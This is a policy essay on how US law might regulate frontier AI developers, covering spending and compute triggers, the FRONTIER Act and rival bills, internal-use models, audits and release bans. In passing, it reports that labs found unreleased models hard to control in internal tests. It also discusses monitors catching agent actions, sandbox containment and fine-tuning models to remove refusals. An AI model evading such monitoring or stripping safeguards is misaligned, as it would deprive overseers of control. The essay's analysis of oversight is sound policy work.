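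Pretraining loss, a possible shortcut, measures how well a raw language model compresses text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or answer questions. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One difficulty is that a laboratory could use later training to make the model a much better hacker without changing its pretraining loss.

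### Measuring the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a characteristic of the company to decide whether the duty applies. Their sample wording covers developers that spent more than $1 billion last year, or plan to spend that much this year, on research and development aimed at general-purpose models. A covered company's duties can extend to its security, staff and in-house use of AI.

They compare drug regulation with bank regulation. The law can approve each drug because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but it supervises the bank itself because a failure in the bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A frontier laboratory is more like the bank, because it keeps changing its models and the systems around them. A rule on individual models also wouldn't cover an employee who sabotages a laboratory's security, the theft of a secret training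 method, or dozens of small models that become dangerous by working together.

A company could try to avoid the trigger by splitting $1.6 billion of research among four subsidiaries, each spending $400 million. Bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few firms at the frontier that such a split would be hard to hide.

If the law measured a developer's size by revenue, it would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, however powerful the laboratory's models are. Measuring size by spending would close this gap.

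| Case | Over 10^26 operations | Dangerous test result | Firm spends over $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory's biggest model | Covered | Covered, if the test works | Covered |
| The same laboratory's slightly weaker model, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations | Missed | Covered, if the test works | Covered |
| A university's small model that designs viruses | Missed | Covered, if anyone tests it | Missed |
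| A five-person firm that strips the safeguards from open weights | Missed, unless the original training counts | Covered, if anyone tests it | Missed |
| A startup's ordinary chatbot in some future year when 10^26 operations are cheap | Covered needlessly | Not covered | Not covered |

Firm size is the best trigger for routine duties on large laboratories, because the duties then apply whatever training method the laboratories use next. It doesn't cover the virus designer or the five-person firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit this and say they don't have a very good answer for a world in which many small firms can build dangerous models. Kaplan's disclosure makes that world more likely, since a company that needs less computation also needs less money.

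A drafter could therefore add a narrow capability rule for developers of any size, starting with tools for designing pathogens. The rule would cover some university research. But universities that grow dangerous viruses already have to follow biosafety rules, and few people think those rules have stopped academic research in biology.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has been trying combinations of these triggers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that on 23 July they and four colleagues from both parties introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. The stated purpose of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is federal oversight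 of both "the development and deployment" of frontier AI, so it clearly crosses LeCun's line between regulating applications and regulating development.

The July version divides developers into tiers, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes:

| Developer | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publishes a report on a new or substantially modified model before or when deploying it |
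| Large frontier developer | Also reports catastrophic risks from its models, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also faces checks by an outside organisation that the government licenses |

The report describes the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks, and the developer may black out trade secrets and security details. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The penalty is up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a report that was 30 days late could lead to a $30 million penalty. That would ruin many startups but hardly affect the largest laboratories, which is a good reason to set a maximum penalty rather than a fixed one.

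On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) presents the bill as far-reaching. Developers can learn what the sponsors want from an outline, but their lawyers need statutory wording to advise them on whether the law applies.

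Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a stronger proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

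None of these proposals is law as of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and its sponsors are still rewriting it.

### Training, internal use or release

Bengio wants developers to prove safety before training as well as before release. A laboratory can't test a model that doesn't exist, so requiring that proof before training would either stop the work or reward confident guesses. But the laboratory can show at that stage how it will protect the weights from theft and isolate the model during tests.

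After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A duty to contain models would apply before release, but developers would not need permission to train them. It would be like requiring a chemistry laboratory to have a fume cupboard, which leaves the chemist free to choose her experiments. LeCun blamed the incidents on badly built sandboxes, so he should find this developer duty the easiest to accept.

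If a duty begins at release, the rule has to define what counts as a new model. Laboratories change their models constantly, and a full report on every weekly update would mean about 50 reports a year that nobody would read. A rule limited to big changes has to define "big", and a developer could avoid it by splitting one big change into ten small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all the models they are training, storing or deploying. A company would report separately on any major decision between those dates, whether or not it called the result a new model. If the regular reports were quarterly, a company would file four a year plus a few extra.

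### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Axios reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

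A use-based rule applies to such a model only when the laboratory uses it for something on the list. If Anthropic ranked its own job applicants with the November model, Colorado's new statute could apply to Anthropic as an employer. If the company traded shares with it, financial regulators could get involved. But the company would most likely use it to write software and help build the next model, and neither use is on the usual lists.

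Adding "AI research" to the list would regulate development under another name, as would counting a test as a use, so the drafter might as well write an explicit duty for developers.

Keeping a model inside the laboratory removes some dangers. Strangers can't ask it for help with a nerve agent, and they can't download it unless someone steals it first. But the laboratory's own AI agents may have access to its code, computers and security systems. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

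A duty that starts only at release also gives companies a reason not to release. If releasing a model means months of testing and publicity, a cautious company may use it only in-house, and the public then loses both the product and the information about it. The July FRONTIER Act addresses this for large developers by including internal use in their reports on catastrophic risk.

Companies could report useful facts about internal use without describing their methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The measure of oversight is the most useful for a safety regulator. Suppose a laboratory's agents take a million actions a day and its monitors can stop 99% of them in time. The regulator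 would know to focus on the remaining 10,000, even if nearly all of them are harmless.

### What the developer has to do

A reporting duty interferes least with research. A developer that publishes open weights usually describes the model anyway, and requiring a proper description doesn't prevent the release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes existing laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois, which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

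Developers can meet a testing requirement only if someone knows how to do the tests, however reasonable the requirement sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for a federal framework because its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. If lawmakers impose the duty before those methods exist, developers could end up in the same position as European companies waiting for their technical standards.

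Congress could first pay for the science, require reports in the meantime, and make each test compulsory once evaluators have shown that it works. The Great American AI Act would give the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, $100 million a year instead of $15 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But some tests, such as checking whether a sandbox is connected to the internet, don't need years of research, and a drafter shouldn't delay them until the harder ones are ready.

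Outside audits check whether the reports are true, but their weakness is access to evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, discloses that Anthropic had blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk the auditors were studying.

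A statute can require an auditor to give the regulator the full evidence, which the company can't edit, and to publish a shorter version. The auditors need to be independent of the companies they inspect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write rules on auditors' funding and conflicts of interest, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

LeCun's objections are strongest against the power to block a release. A mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken report because it keeps a useful model from everyone. Officials also have a strong incentive to refuse, since the newspapers would blame them for a disaster. But of these measures, only the power to block can stop an open-weight release before it becomes irreversible.

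Anthropic drafted a confidential bill, leaked in October, that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it.

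A threshold of this kind sets how bad the harm must be, but someone also has to decide how likely it must be. A one-in-ten chance of $1 billion in damage and a one-in-a-million chance both "threaten" that amount, though the expected loss is $100 million in the first case and $1,000 in the second. Unless the statute gives a probability, or at least a word such as "substantial", a nervous official could block almost any capable model or a judge could allow it.

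A drafter can limit the power further by requiring written reasons, making a block expire after, say, 60 days unless the government renews it with new evidence, and guaranteeing a quick hearing. The court challenge discussed in the Senate talks would help only if it is fast, because a model will be obsolete if the company takes two years to win. These limits would also improve on the June order against Fable and Mythos, which arrived as a private letter.

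### An exemption for research

"Research" is a poor word for an exemption because nearly everything a frontier laboratory does could qualify. The EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The word "solely" excludes a company that plans to sell its model, but a company that keeps its best model in-house to do research might try to use the exemption.

A firm-size trigger removes most of the difficulty. A professor who doesn't spend $1 billion a year needs no exemption, because the duty never applied to her. The remaining cases are about publication, cooperation and size, and a drafter could handle them roughly like this:

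1. Nobody needs permission to publish a method, a proof or an experimental result.
2. An organisation below the size threshold owes no developer duty, except under a rule on a named hazard such as pathogen design.
3. A covered company doesn't escape its duties by calling its work research, or by keeping the model to itself.
4. When a university works with a covered company on the company's computers, the company carries the duty.
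5. A covered company may not sue or cut off outside researchers for testing its public models in good faith.

The first rule protects what LeCun values most, but a published method could let small firms train dangerous models cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about foreign governments stealing such methods, but note that a statute describing which algorithms are dangerous might itself reveal them. A drafter can require a company to guard against theft without restricting what scientists publish. LeCun has accepted that safety might sometimes be a reason to publish less, and for now that decision is better left to the scientists and whoever funds them.

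A law that slowed down AI progress would need a much more intrusive definition. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and separate research that makes models more capable from everything else. In one of their examples, capability work falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. An official or auditor would have to decide whether an experiment on making models reason more clearly was safety or capability research, and it could easily be both. A duty to contain, test and report doesn't require anyone to make that distinction, so a legislator who wants to protect research has good reason to prefer it.

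### Where development ends and use begins

The Great American AI Act instead separates development from use and deployment. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but not those on use or deployment, according to the Roll Call article that ArcaMax republished. Trahan's office says in the FAQ that the Act would turn California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois frontier laws into federal law.

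LeCun also separates development from use, but for a different purpose. He would leave development unregulated, whereas the draft would give it a single regulator and let the 50 states regulate uses. A startup might still welcome the draft's approach because it would have only one set of rules on training to read. But several disputes about where development ends and use begins are hard to settle.

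The software firm fine-tunes an existing model on old job applications, and a state requires it to test the result for bias. The firm could argue that the state is regulating development, because fine-tuning is a form of training. The state could answer that the rule is about hiring and would apply equally to a spreadsheet. The state has the better argument, and the word "specifically" supports it.

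Suppose another firm fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals. This took little computation with Llama 2, so the amount of extra training is a bad test of whether a firm has become a developer. A better test is whether the change adds a listed dangerous capability or removes a safeguard against one. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists "material modification" among the terms the Act defines, and much of the Act's effect on small firms would depend on that definition.

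A state may want AI-generated images to carry a hidden watermark. A law requiring websites and image services to mark what they publish looks like a rule on use, while one requiring the developer to train the model so that every image comes out marked looks like a rule on development. The two may have the same result for a hosted service, but not for open weights, because a user who runs the model at home can leave out a mark that a separate program adds. If the state chooses the wording that survives a court challenge, the images it cares about most could go unmarked.

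Rules on training data are harder still to classify. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary of the data behind their generative models when they offer the models to the public, so the duty arises on release even though the information is about development. A document from Trahan's office discusses this law alongside the draft, and a company could plausibly argue either that the law regulates development or that it doesn't. Congress can avoid years of litigation by naming each such law in the statute instead of relying on the two words.

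Suppose a state requires companies to keep a human in charge of any agent that can change critical software. A bank would have to comply, but a laboratory whose agent is rewriting the training code for its next model could claim that this is development, which only Congress may regulate. The work is both use and development, because the laboratory is using one model to develop another. If the law leaves such work to the federal government, the federal statute needs a duty that covers it, or nobody will regulate the most powerful agents. The FRONTIER Act's reference to internal use is a start, but reporting a risk doesn't keep a human in charge of the agent.

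### Whether the rule would last

Critics say that compute thresholds go out of date quickly, and Anthropic's changing position supports them. It described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53 in 2025, and by June 2026 it wanted a threshold one-tenth as high. A regulator could keep adjusting the number, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that officials would have the expertise to keep up. They expect the list of leading companies to change far more slowly than the technology. That seems right for the next few years, and a statute can require Congress to review the trigger after a fixed period. Letting engineers choose the method, as SB 1047 did, will also help the duty last.

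Another worry is that the duty will eventually cover small developers. The investor David Sacks argued that Anthropic's draft, with its threshold of 10^25 operations, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right if computation is the only test, since computing gets cheaper every year. The duty should therefore apply only to developers that also exceed a size threshold. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.2% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $10 million one. Exempting small firms doesn't help a startup whose supplier stops publishing open weights, which is a reason to keep the duties on release light wherever the tests find no severe hazard.

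The last objection is that a regulator of models will gradually start regulating their uses. The FRONTIER Act could allow this, because the developer's report has to list the model's intended uses. An official who reads that a model is intended for hiring might ask for evidence that it is fair to applicants, then for evidence about lending and medicine. Eventually the laboratory might have to defend every product its customers could build, which is the burden Ng feared for the maker of electric motors.

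Limits in the statute can prevent much of this. The statute can confine the regulator to a closed list of catastrophic risks, let it read about intended uses without approving them, and leave discrimination to the agencies that already deal with it. The July bill provides little of this detail. It creates the office of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, although that official would set the minimum requirements for every covered developer's safety framework. The regulator would have to work out its own boundaries, and the companies with the most lawyers would help shape them.
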